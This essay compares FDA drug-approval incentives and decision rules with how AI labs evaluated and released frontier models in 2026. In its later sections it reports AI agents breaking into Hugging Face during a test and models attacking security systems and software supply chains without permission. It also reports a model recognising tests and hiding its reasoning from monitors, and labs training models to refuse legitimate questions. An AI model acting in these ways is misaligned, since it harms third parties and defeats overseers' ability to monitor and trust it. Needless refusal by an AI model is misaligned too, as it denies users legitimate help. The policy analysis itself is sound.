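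The reports can give very different totals even for deaths. Philipson and colleagues' figures come to about 360 deaths for each withdrawn drug. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each safety withdrawal was associated with almost 30,000 additional reports involving a death, about eighty times as many. They warned that their figure was only suggestive, partly because a report does not prove that the drug caused the death.

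The other evidence gives little support to the idea that short reviews are dangerous in themselves. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found no link between the length of a review and later problems, and the Yale researchers found fewer problems after the fastest reviews. But these findings do not show that the FDA could safely shorten every review, because reviewers could miss something important in a complicated application if they went through it as quickly as a clear one.

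### The national priority vouchers

The FDA tried something close to this in June 2025, when Marty Makary, then its commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. The programme aimed to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two. A company could receive a voucher for a drug that met a national priority, such as treating a serious unmet need, lowering prices or moving production to the United States. The legal standard for approval did not change.

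By 12 November 2026, the FDA had given vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Several reached the market at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. But the vouchers did not account for all of the speed, since the FDA approved the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib about as quickly as it usually approves breakthrough cancer drugs.

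The programme combined shorter reviews with more staff attention and heavy pressure to finish. Companies could submit their data in stages and talk to reviewers more often, which may let the FDA save time without skipping work. Review teams passed their recommendations to a council that discussed them with senior officials. Critics complained that the FDA chose drugs in secret and that the programme had no legal basis, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?*. They also suspected that political appointees were doing reviewers' work and that companies were receiving vouchers in return for price cuts or investment. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's new drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported in June 2026.

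The 1992 law set deadlines and paid for more reviewers, but the voucher programme began while the FDA was losing staff. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure the year before. If experienced reviewers have to drop other work to finish a voucher drug in two months, patients may wait longer for other drugs, which would offset some of the time the voucher saves.

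Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has issued no new vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department says it is continuing. News reports disagree about the existing vouchers. pharmaphorum reported that the FDA had cleared no voucher drugs since Makary left, while McGovern counted five approvals and named two. Career scientists now set the timetable for the drugs still under review.

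Nobody yet knows whether the voucher drugs are less safe than others. The programme was less than a year and a half old in November 2026, while the typical first safety event in the Yale data came 4.2 years after approval. There are also too few drugs to compare. At the usual withdrawal rate of about 1.4%, the expected number of withdrawals among twelve drugs is 0.17. If the vouchers tripled the risk, the expected number would be 0.5, and the most likely result would still be no withdrawals.

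Very many people could take some of these drugs, though. The FDA used vouchers to approve Foundayo, a weight-loss pill, and Lipfendra, a pill that lowers cholesterol. Getting either to patients eight months sooner could do a lot of good, but a mistake about either could cause harm on the scale of Vioxx.

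## Two kinds of error, and who is blamed for each

The 1992 deadlines gave FDA staff a reason to approve some drugs too soon, but many critics think the staff usually have stronger reasons to wait too long. It helps to work out how much caution would be right before asking whether a regulator or an AI lab tends to be too cautious or not cautious enough.

### False positives and false negatives

A wrongful release puts out a product that does more harm than good, and a wrongful delay holds back one that does more good than harm. Statisticians make a similar distinction between a false positive, or Type I error, in which a test shows an effect that does not exist, and a false negative, or Type II error, in which it misses a real one.

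| | Benefit exceeds harm | Harm exceeds benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Correct | Wrongful release (like a false positive) |
| Hold back | Wrongful delay (like a false negative) | Correct |

People easily confuse the numbered labels, and The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, has them the other way round.

These two errors match the statistical ones only loosely. A trial usually tests whether a drug works, and a drug can work as intended and still do more harm than good. A false negative also need not be a final refusal. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* also counts it as a Type II error when a better drug is not approved because the data are still immature. Critics of the drug lag mostly complain about this kind of error.

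A bad outcome also does not prove that someone decided badly. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes work by Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting, who argue that a regulator did not necessarily err in approving a drug later withdrawn for safety reasons if nobody could have detected the harm during the approval process. A fair judge would ask what the evidence showed at the time.

### When to release

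Suppose a product has a probability *p* of doing net harm *H*, and otherwise does net benefit *B*. The expected result of releasing it is

*(1 − p) × B − p × H*

This is above zero when *B* is greater than *p × (B + H)*, so the rule is

*release if p < B ÷ (B + H)*

If *B* is 100 and the possible harm *H* is a mild 50, release is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 67%. If *H* is a catastrophic 50,000, the chance has to be below 0.2%. Once *H* is much larger than *B*, making the harm ten times as large cuts the highest acceptable chance to about a tenth.

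The rule is hard to use because nobody can reliably tell a 0.2% chance of disaster from a 2% chance for a new kind of product, and the right decision may depend on the difference. The rule also compares releasing the product now with never releasing it, when testing for longer is usually an option.

### When to stop testing

Another week of tests is useful only if it might change the decision:

*value of a week = chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided − a week's forgone benefit*

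Suppose *B* is 100 and each week of waiting uses up 2 of it. The product has a 10% chance of doing net harm of 500. A week of tests catches a harmful product 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

The release rule gives a limit of 100 ÷ 600, or 17%. The chance of harm is below that limit, so releasing the product at once is better than never releasing it. But the first week of tests has a 4% chance of revealing a harm of 500, so testing for that week gains 20 on average and loses only about 2. If the tests find nothing, the chance of harm falls to 6.3%, and another week of tests is worth less.

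| Week | Chance of harm at the start | Expected loss avoided | Expected benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.9% | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Testing should stop after five weeks, even though a 0.9% chance of harm remains. If the harm were 50,000 instead of 500, testing should continue for 14 weeks. A harm a hundred times as large needs less than three times as much testing, because each clean week removes about 40% of the remaining risk.

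That last assumption is doubtful, because a test that missed a danger once will often miss it again. Suppose the tests cannot detect half of the possible dangers. The chance of harm then never falls below about 5%, however long the testing lasts. With a harm of 500, this is still well under the limit, and the developer should release the product after a few weeks. With a harm of 50,000, no amount of this testing would justify release. The developer would need a different kind of test or a way to reduce the harm.

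Testing also can't inform the decision to launch if the company will launch whatever the results show. Waiting for the results then only delays the benefit.

Statisticians use the same reasoning to decide how many patients a trial should have. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* applies it to rare diseases, where a large trial may be impossible.

### A different standard for each disease

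By convention, a drug for any disease passes a trial if a useless drug would do as well no more than 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what this threshold should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

They assumed that a useless drug still has side effects, and gave these a cost of 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. The cost of rejecting a good drug depends on how severe the disease is:

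*severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)*

They also counted the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug, and the loss to all patients when a larger trial delays a good one. They then looked for the threshold and trial size with the lowest expected cost. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), includes these results:

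| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 paper gives a range of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the earlier version, the usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which many patients live with for years.

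Critics of the FDA like the pancreatic cancer result. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, used the study to argue that the agency is far too conservative and that sick people are dying as a result. But for 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial in the model was larger than a conventional one, which needs 1,345 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. Missing a good drug does so much harm in the model that the best trials are large enough to detect one about 98% of the time. If the FDA adopted these standards, it would accept weaker evidence for most deadly diseases, but patients might wait longer for the trials to finish.

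The thresholds also depend on the assumption that half of the drugs tested work. If that is true for pancreatic cancer, about 22% of the drugs approved at a 27.9% threshold would be useless. If only a quarter work, the share rises to 46%, and the threshold should be stricter. The calculation also assumes that side effects are equally harmful for every disease, although cancer drugs are often unusually toxic, and it leaves out what patients and insurers would spend on the useless drugs. On the other hand, the FDA long expected two successful trials, so its real standard was often much stricter than 2.5%.

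The right approval threshold may depend on profits as well as on the disease. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) considers companies that might test a drug they doubt, hoping it passes by chance, and assumes a large trial costs $200 million. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, testing it is profitable on average only if approval is worth more than $8 billion. The paper suggests that the FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs, since companies have less reason to gamble on them.

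### Whether regulators lean towards delay

Officials might not follow the best rule even if they knew it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, argues that FDA officials get blamed for only one of the two errors. If an approved drug makes a child seriously ill, reporters interview the parents and Congress may hold hearings. If a child dies because a drug that would have cured them wasn't approved, the parents will probably never find out.

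The essay quotes Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were good but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. The story is good evidence that some officials thought this way, but weaker evidence that patients suffered for it, because the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application.

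If fear of blame drives the FDA's refusals, the agency should refuse drugs that its outside advisers support, because they see much of the same evidence but take less of the blame. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this. In a study of meetings from 2010 to 2015, 81% of the disagreements were over products that the advisers supported and the FDA did not approve. But a study that ran to 2021 found that the FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended. The agency may have become bolder. It also weighs matters that the advisers do not consider, so not every refusal is a sign of fear.

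Another weakness of the argument is that the victims of a bad drug are often invisible too, as they would have been if the heart drug torcetrapib had gone on sale. Officials therefore have good reason to fear approving a drug that causes a strange and sudden injury, but much less reason to fear one that makes a common disease slightly more common.

### Reputation and the AIDS protests

Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who studied the deadlines, explains the FDA's behaviour differently. His 2010 book *Reputation and Power* argues that the agency protects its standing with several audiences, including Congress, scientists, companies and patients. *Drug Kingpin*, Miller's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists four parts of this reputation: whether the agency makes the right decisions, has the expertise to make them, follows proper procedure, and shows compassion.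 The FDA looks incompetent if it approves a dangerous drug and heartless if it keeps a promising one from dying patients.

If Carpenter is right, the FDA will review drugs faster when the people waiting for them are better able to complain. According to Forrest and colleagues, Carpenter found that reviews from 1977 to 2000 were shorter for diseases with wealthier patient groups and more media coverage. Carpenter also told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in as a review deadline approaches. However, this evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and Carpenter led five of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found.

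AIDS was the clearest case of patients making the harm of delay visible. On 11 October 1988, protesters tried to take over the FDA's headquarters, chanting "Hey, hey, FDA, how many people have you killed today?" Organisers estimated the crowd at 1,100 to 1,500, and police arrested at least 120 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices*. AIDS patients knew what disease they had and that it would probably kill them, and many knew which drugs they were waiting for. Heart patients in the 1970s who would have lived longer on beta-blockers usually knew none of this.

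The FDA announced faster procedures later that month. A former FDA employee, writing in the magazine Asterisk, reports Carpenter's view that AIDS and cancer patients changed the agency far more than criticism of the drug lag had, because the patients threatened its moral reputation. One senior official later said that the agency had been "protecting people to death".

Davis and Abraham (2013), in *The Political Economy of ‘Innovative’ Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, think the protesters get too much of the credit. The FDA had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 after a review of three and a half months, based on one trial with 281 patients. When the protesters arrived the following year, no company had a new AIDS drug waiting for approval. Industry and the Reagan administration had been pushing for faster reviews since 1981. That year Congressman James Scheuer blamed "regulatory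 overkill" at the FDA for thousands of pointless deaths. Between 1980 and 1985, the agency issued 30% of its innovative drug approvals in December, compared with the 8% expected by chance, apparently because staff wanted to raise the year's total. The new procedures of October 1988 also began as a request from a White House task force on deregulation, and some activists suspected that officials had timed the announcement to help George Bush's presidential campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*.

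On either account, the simple version of the blame argument is wrong, because the FDA came under heavy pressure to approve drugs sooner. Davis and Abraham's evidence also points to drug companies, which the argument tends to overlook. Although patients may not know how a delay harms them, the companies know very well how much money it costs them, and they can afford to complain.

People can press for faster approval and still want evidence. ACT UP, the group behind the protest, was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025). Gregg Gonsalves, a veteran of the group, recalls in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that the group's motto became "Access AND answers". He regrets that opponents of regulation took up its early slogan, "the FDA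 is killing us".

Blame for releasing a bad drug can still be severe. The Asterisk essay reports that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, after Vioxx. The FDA probably does lean towards delay when a drug's possible harms are striking and the patients who need it are scattered or don't know about it. It may lean towards approval when patients are organised or a company has a lot of money at stake.

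### A lab that reviews itself

FDA officials do not lose money when they delay a drug, but an AI lab does when it holds back a model. It gives up revenue every week while still paying for staff and servers. If the model does harm, the lab bears some of the damage through lawsuits and a worse reputation, and other people bear the rest.

Suppose the lab keeps a share *b* of the benefit and bears a share *h* of the harm. A lab that looks only at its own interests would follow a different rule:

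*release if p < bB ÷ (bB + hH)*

When the two shares are equal, this is the same as the original rule. Suppose again that *B* is 100 and *H* is 500, so that the right limit is 17%. A lab that keeps 20% of the benefit and bears 5% of the harm would release the model at any risk below 44%. If it bore 40% of the harm instead, it would release the model only at a risk below 9%, which is too cautious. So a selfish lab is too quick to release if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit, and too slow if its share of the harm is larger.

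A lab can bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its latest funding round, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If one of its models did $100 trillion of damage, the company and its shareholders would bear at most about 1% of it. If Anthropic also kept 10% of the model's benefit, self-interest would lead it to accept about ten times as much risk as it should.

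Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public warns that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them, but they do not make the company pay for harm to anyone else. Investors may also add to the pressure to release models. Morningstar advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

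In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its 2023 commitment to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentator's blog post. This fits the view that labs lean towards release, though the company gave pressure from rivals as its reason.

There is also a good case that blame makes labs too careful. Safety is central to Anthropic's brand, so a serious accident could cost it more than the damages a court would award. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that the company's filing lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk. The company also withheld Mythos from general release when no law required it to.

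Blame probably has its strongest effect on which questions a model will answer. Suppose people ask 100,000 questions about dangerous doses of medicines, nearly all of them for good reasons. Each answer is worth $1 to the person asking and earns the lab one cent. One answer leads to an injury that costs $20,000, and a court makes the lab pay the full amount. The answers do $100,000 of good and $20,000 of harm, so the model should give them. But the lab would earn $1,000 and lose $20,000, so it would do better to train the model to refuse. The injured person can sue and talk to reporters, while a refusal would only annoy the other 99,999 people.

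A lab has more reason than the FDA to correct a needless refusal, because users notice it immediately and can take their question to another lab's model. Patients rarely know about a drug that the FDA has not approved, and they have no second regulator to turn to.

A single lab could easily make both mistakes. It could be too strict about individual answers, because a lawyer can trace an injury to a particular conversation, and too quick to release a model that might cause a catastrophe, because it could never pay for the damage. A model's refusals are therefore very poor evidence about whether the lab tested it for long enough, although people who find a chatbot absurdly cautious sometimes conclude that its maker is overcautious about everything.

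## Pre-release evaluation of AI models: what is done and how long it takes

Judging whether a lab tests its models for too long or not long enough requires knowing what it tests and how long that takes. Labs publish a great deal about the tests, mostly in system cards, the documents they release with new models, but much less about how long the tests take. The public record is fullest for the models OpenAI released in 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

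### What the labs test

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI systems. For each, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one above it, and a model that crosses either one needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also use thresholds, and both cover weapons and AI research.

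GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed the model's ability to attack software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI wrote a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the protections of both.

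Evaluators spend some of this time writing new tests, because the old ones become too easy for newer models or their answers may be in the training data. Drug companies rarely have this problem. For example, they can measure blood pressure in a trial much as they did fifty years ago.

Labs also test how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according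 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

People and automated attackers test the safeguards by trying to trick the model into helping with something dangerous. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the disguised hacking requests in OpenAI's set, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters would stop some of the requests that the model did not refuse.

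Outside testers repeat some of this work and add tests of their own. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges in one set, up from 17% for Sol, but none of the "elite" ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

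None of these testers can stop a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy that year left the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", and Google DeepMind also relies on internal bodies. An outside tester is therefore more like an FDA advisory committee than the FDA itself, except that a lab chooses many of its outside testers.

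### Steps during training and steps after it

OpenAI began evaluating GPT-6 Astra well before it was ready for release. While Astra was still an "upcoming" model, OpenAI announced that, given strong preliminary results, it could not rule out the Critical level. New versions then had to pass a set of behaviour tests before employees could use them, followed by a period of restricted use before more employees could use them as coding agents. OpenAI introduced these internal steps in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in.

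OpenAI does not say which steps determined its launch dates, but the order of the work suggests which ones could add time.

| Step | When it happens | Whether it is likely to delay release |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of dangerous abilities | While training continues | No, unless the results are bad |
| Behaviour tests before employees can use a version | Between training and internal use | Yes, though other work can continue |
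| Restricted and then wider internal use | After the behaviour tests | Partly, since other tests can run at the same time |
| Outside testing | The last few weeks, on nearly finished versions | Only if it takes longer than the lab's other preparations |
| Repairing safeguards and testing them again | After a bad result | Yes, if the repairs run past the planned launch |
| Final decision | At the end | Probably by a few days at most |

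The length of a test can be very different from the delay it causes. Suppose a lab needs four weeks after training to set up servers, fix bugs and prepare a launch. If outsiders test the model during three of those weeks, the testing does not delay the release. If they can start only after that work is finished, the testing delays the release by three weeks. Labs do not publish the schedules that would show which happened.

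### How long the testing takes

GPT-4 is the usual point of comparison. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and said it had spent six months making the model safer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

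The most exact timetable for 2026 comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports its first findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
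| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

Three weeks is much longer than the "days" of 2025 and far shorter than the six months of GPT-4. But it covers only one tester's work on one kind of risk. OpenAI probably began its own tests earlier, and it has not published how long they took. No comparable timetable appears to be public for the 2026 models of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Google has sometimes published its documents after the model was available. In 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a model card, its equivalent of a system card.

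SecureBio's four days were enough to find an important problem. One of its tests measures whether a model will help a user get around the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. In pre-release tests with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The filters had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been safe anyway. But attackers can sometimes get past a filter, and OpenAI may switch the filters off for customers it trusts.

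The episode supports short tests, since the first week of testing is usually the most valuable. It is also evidence against skipping tests for a modest update. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology was about the same as its predecessor's. It scored about 61% on a test of practical virology questions, three points more than GPT-6 Astra, while human experts scored about 22%. Someone who looked only at its abilities would have seen little reason to recheck its safeguards.

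Other problems may take longer to find. On 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked other people's software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on. OpenAI had described the model at launch as better aligned than its predecessor. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests, but the launch documents alone gave a more favorable picture.

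Automated attackers can try far more tricks in a day than a team of people could in a month, and much of the work for one model can be reused for the next, so the time spent testing doesn't by itself show that OpenAI tests its models much less than it did in 2023. Releases have certainly become more frequent. The first, limited release of GPT-6 Astra came 69 days after that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. If OpenAI tested each model for six months after finishing it, as it did with GPT-4, it would have two newer models waiting by the time the first came out.

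A drug may stay on sale for decades, so even a long review is short by comparison. By contrast, a three-week test equals more than a quarter of the 75 days that GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's newest model.

### Testing time and holds

A hold is time during which a lab keeps a finished model from release for safety reasons, usually because a test has gone badly or something else has gone wrong. Testing adds time to every release, including those of safe models, whereas a hold delays only the models that worry the lab. Critics who think labs waste time on needless tests therefore have a much weaker case against a hold that follows a frightening result.

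GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that over "the past several weeks" it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against hacking by users and by the model itself. It released the model two days later. OpenAI did not give the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how many days of access the public lost.

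OpenAI did say that after the Hugging Face break-in it paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. The two weeks may overlap with the "several weeks", so adding them together could overstate the delay. The longer pause may also have delayed Astra's successors more than Astra, in which case Astra's launch date would not reflect the full delay.

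Not all of this was strictly a hold, because some of the delay fell on a model OpenAI was still training, and the two-week pause followed an accident involving models other than Astra. But in each case OpenAI waited because of something it had learned, and it used the time to fix the problem. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks was different, because the company said no incident had prompted it.

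Users had GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the hold, so they lost only the difference between the two models. That difference is probably small for many everyday tasks. It is larger for people who defend computer networks, because they would have gained most from a model that finds unknown flaws. OpenAI limited their access to these abilities even after the launch.

A bad evaluation result does not always delay a release. OpenAI fixed the refusals that SecureBio had complained about within a week, and there is no sign that this delayed the launch. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), the company also found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting some attempts to trick it, and adjusted what the model would refuse before releasing it. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem. If a lab can always fix problems without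 delaying a launch, it may be very efficient, or it may be accepting inadequate fixes to stay on schedule.

### Who had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Britain's testers published an alarming result about its ability to hack on 1 December, but the extent of the danger was already known when the model was released.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April. The designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find flaws they don't know about. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all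 12 of its runs. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded that organisations must reassess their defences now.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The system card OpenAI published with the model already rated it Critical for hacking, the same level OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra in September. AISI's result therefore confirmed, for both models, a judgement that OpenAI had made before the release. One of the models had by then been on sale for almost three months.

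The public record of who tested what is as follows:

| Tester | What it tested | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons, hacking, AI research, behaviour and safeguards | Before release, with results in the system card of 17 November |
| SecureBio | Knowledge of biology, practical biological tasks and refusals | 26 October to 13 November |
| AISI | Behaviour | Almost certainly before release, since the system card includes its findings |
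| AISI | Breaking into Zero Energy | Unclear, with results published on 1 December |

The publication date does not show when AISI ran the Zero Energy test. AISI may have finished before 17 November and told OpenAI privately, or started only after the model went on sale. American officials may have tested the model too, but classified tests leave no public record.

If AISI did finish early, the two-week gap harmed the people defending real networks more than it affected OpenAI's decision. They learned from the system card that the model was dangerous, but a government demonstration that it can take over a well-protected network is more likely to get a security budget approved than a company's own "Critical" rating. When the FDA approves a drug, by contrast, doctors get the label and its warnings the same day.

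GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public that met its High threshold for improving AI systems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also reported that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at hiding its reasoning from monitors. Both findings make three weeks of testing less informative than it would have been for an older model.

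### Whether launch dates work like deadlines

A launch date could put the same kind of pressure on a lab's testers as user-fee deadlines put on FDA reviewers. Testers who found something odd in the last week, with the announcement scheduled and the servers ready, would have to decide whether it was worth delaying the launch.

The clearest evidence is a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Financial Times' report on o3 the following year described similar pressure. Both newspapers relied mainly on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances, but their accounts agree.

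The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. SecureBio delivered its final report on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. That left one full working day to read the report and act on it, which suggests that nobody expected it to change the release date. But by then OpenAI had known SecureBio's main finding for 18 days and had already fixed the problem, so it may well have had good reasons to treat the final report as a formality.

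OpenAI also made several corrections to the system card for GPT-6 Astra after its release. On 22 September it replaced some scores on a set of medical questions because it had set up the original test wrongly, and it noted that it had updated some of the behaviour tests. The corrections could mean that staff rushed to finish the card by launch day, or equally that they kept checking their work afterwards, as the FDA does when it changes a drug's label.

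The hold on GPT-6 Astra is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI delayed a major release when the results were worrying enough. A lab can delay more easily than the FDA could, since no law sets its launch date, it loses no fees by missing that date, and it often hasn't announced one. The pressure comes from its rivals and from its own plans, which its managers can drop.

To find out whether labs behave as the FDA did, researchers would need to compare models released on schedule with models that were delayed. That requires knowing each model's planned launch date when testing began, every later change to that date, and the problems that appeared after release. Labs publish almost none of this. Even with full records, an answer would take years, because a lab that releases a leading model every ten weeks produces only about five a year. The revised study of the FDA's deadlines covered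 314 drugs, and its findings could still be disputed. For now, the claim that launch dates lead to careless testing is plausible but rests on a few insider accounts.

### What the US government did in 2026

The American government already had its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that it had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 6 May, the day after those agreements, Kevin Hassett compared the administration's plans for future models to the FDA's approval of drugs.

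The order that officials drafted was much weaker than that. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), an opinion piece based partly on a leaked draft, reports that labs could have chosen whether to give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch. A clause barred interpreting the order as authorising compulsory licences. The National Security Agency would have run classified tests. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about an hour before it was due, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

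A voluntary order could still have slowed releases if labs felt unable to refuse. Ninety days is longer than the gaps between OpenAI's last three leading models. If the government had used all ninety days and OpenAI had waited each time, the next model would have been ready before the previous one came out. Trump's objection was therefore reasonable as a concern about delay, although the draft gave no one the power to block a release.

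The order that Trump signed in June shortened the period to a maximum of 30 days and kept it voluntary. Even the 1938 drug law was stricter, since it let the FDA stop a drug. Whether the 30 days would delay a model depends on when they start. If officials had received GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day as SecureBio and taken the full 30 days, they would have finished eight days after the model launched. If they had started only when SecureBio delivered its final report, they would have finished 26 days after the launch.

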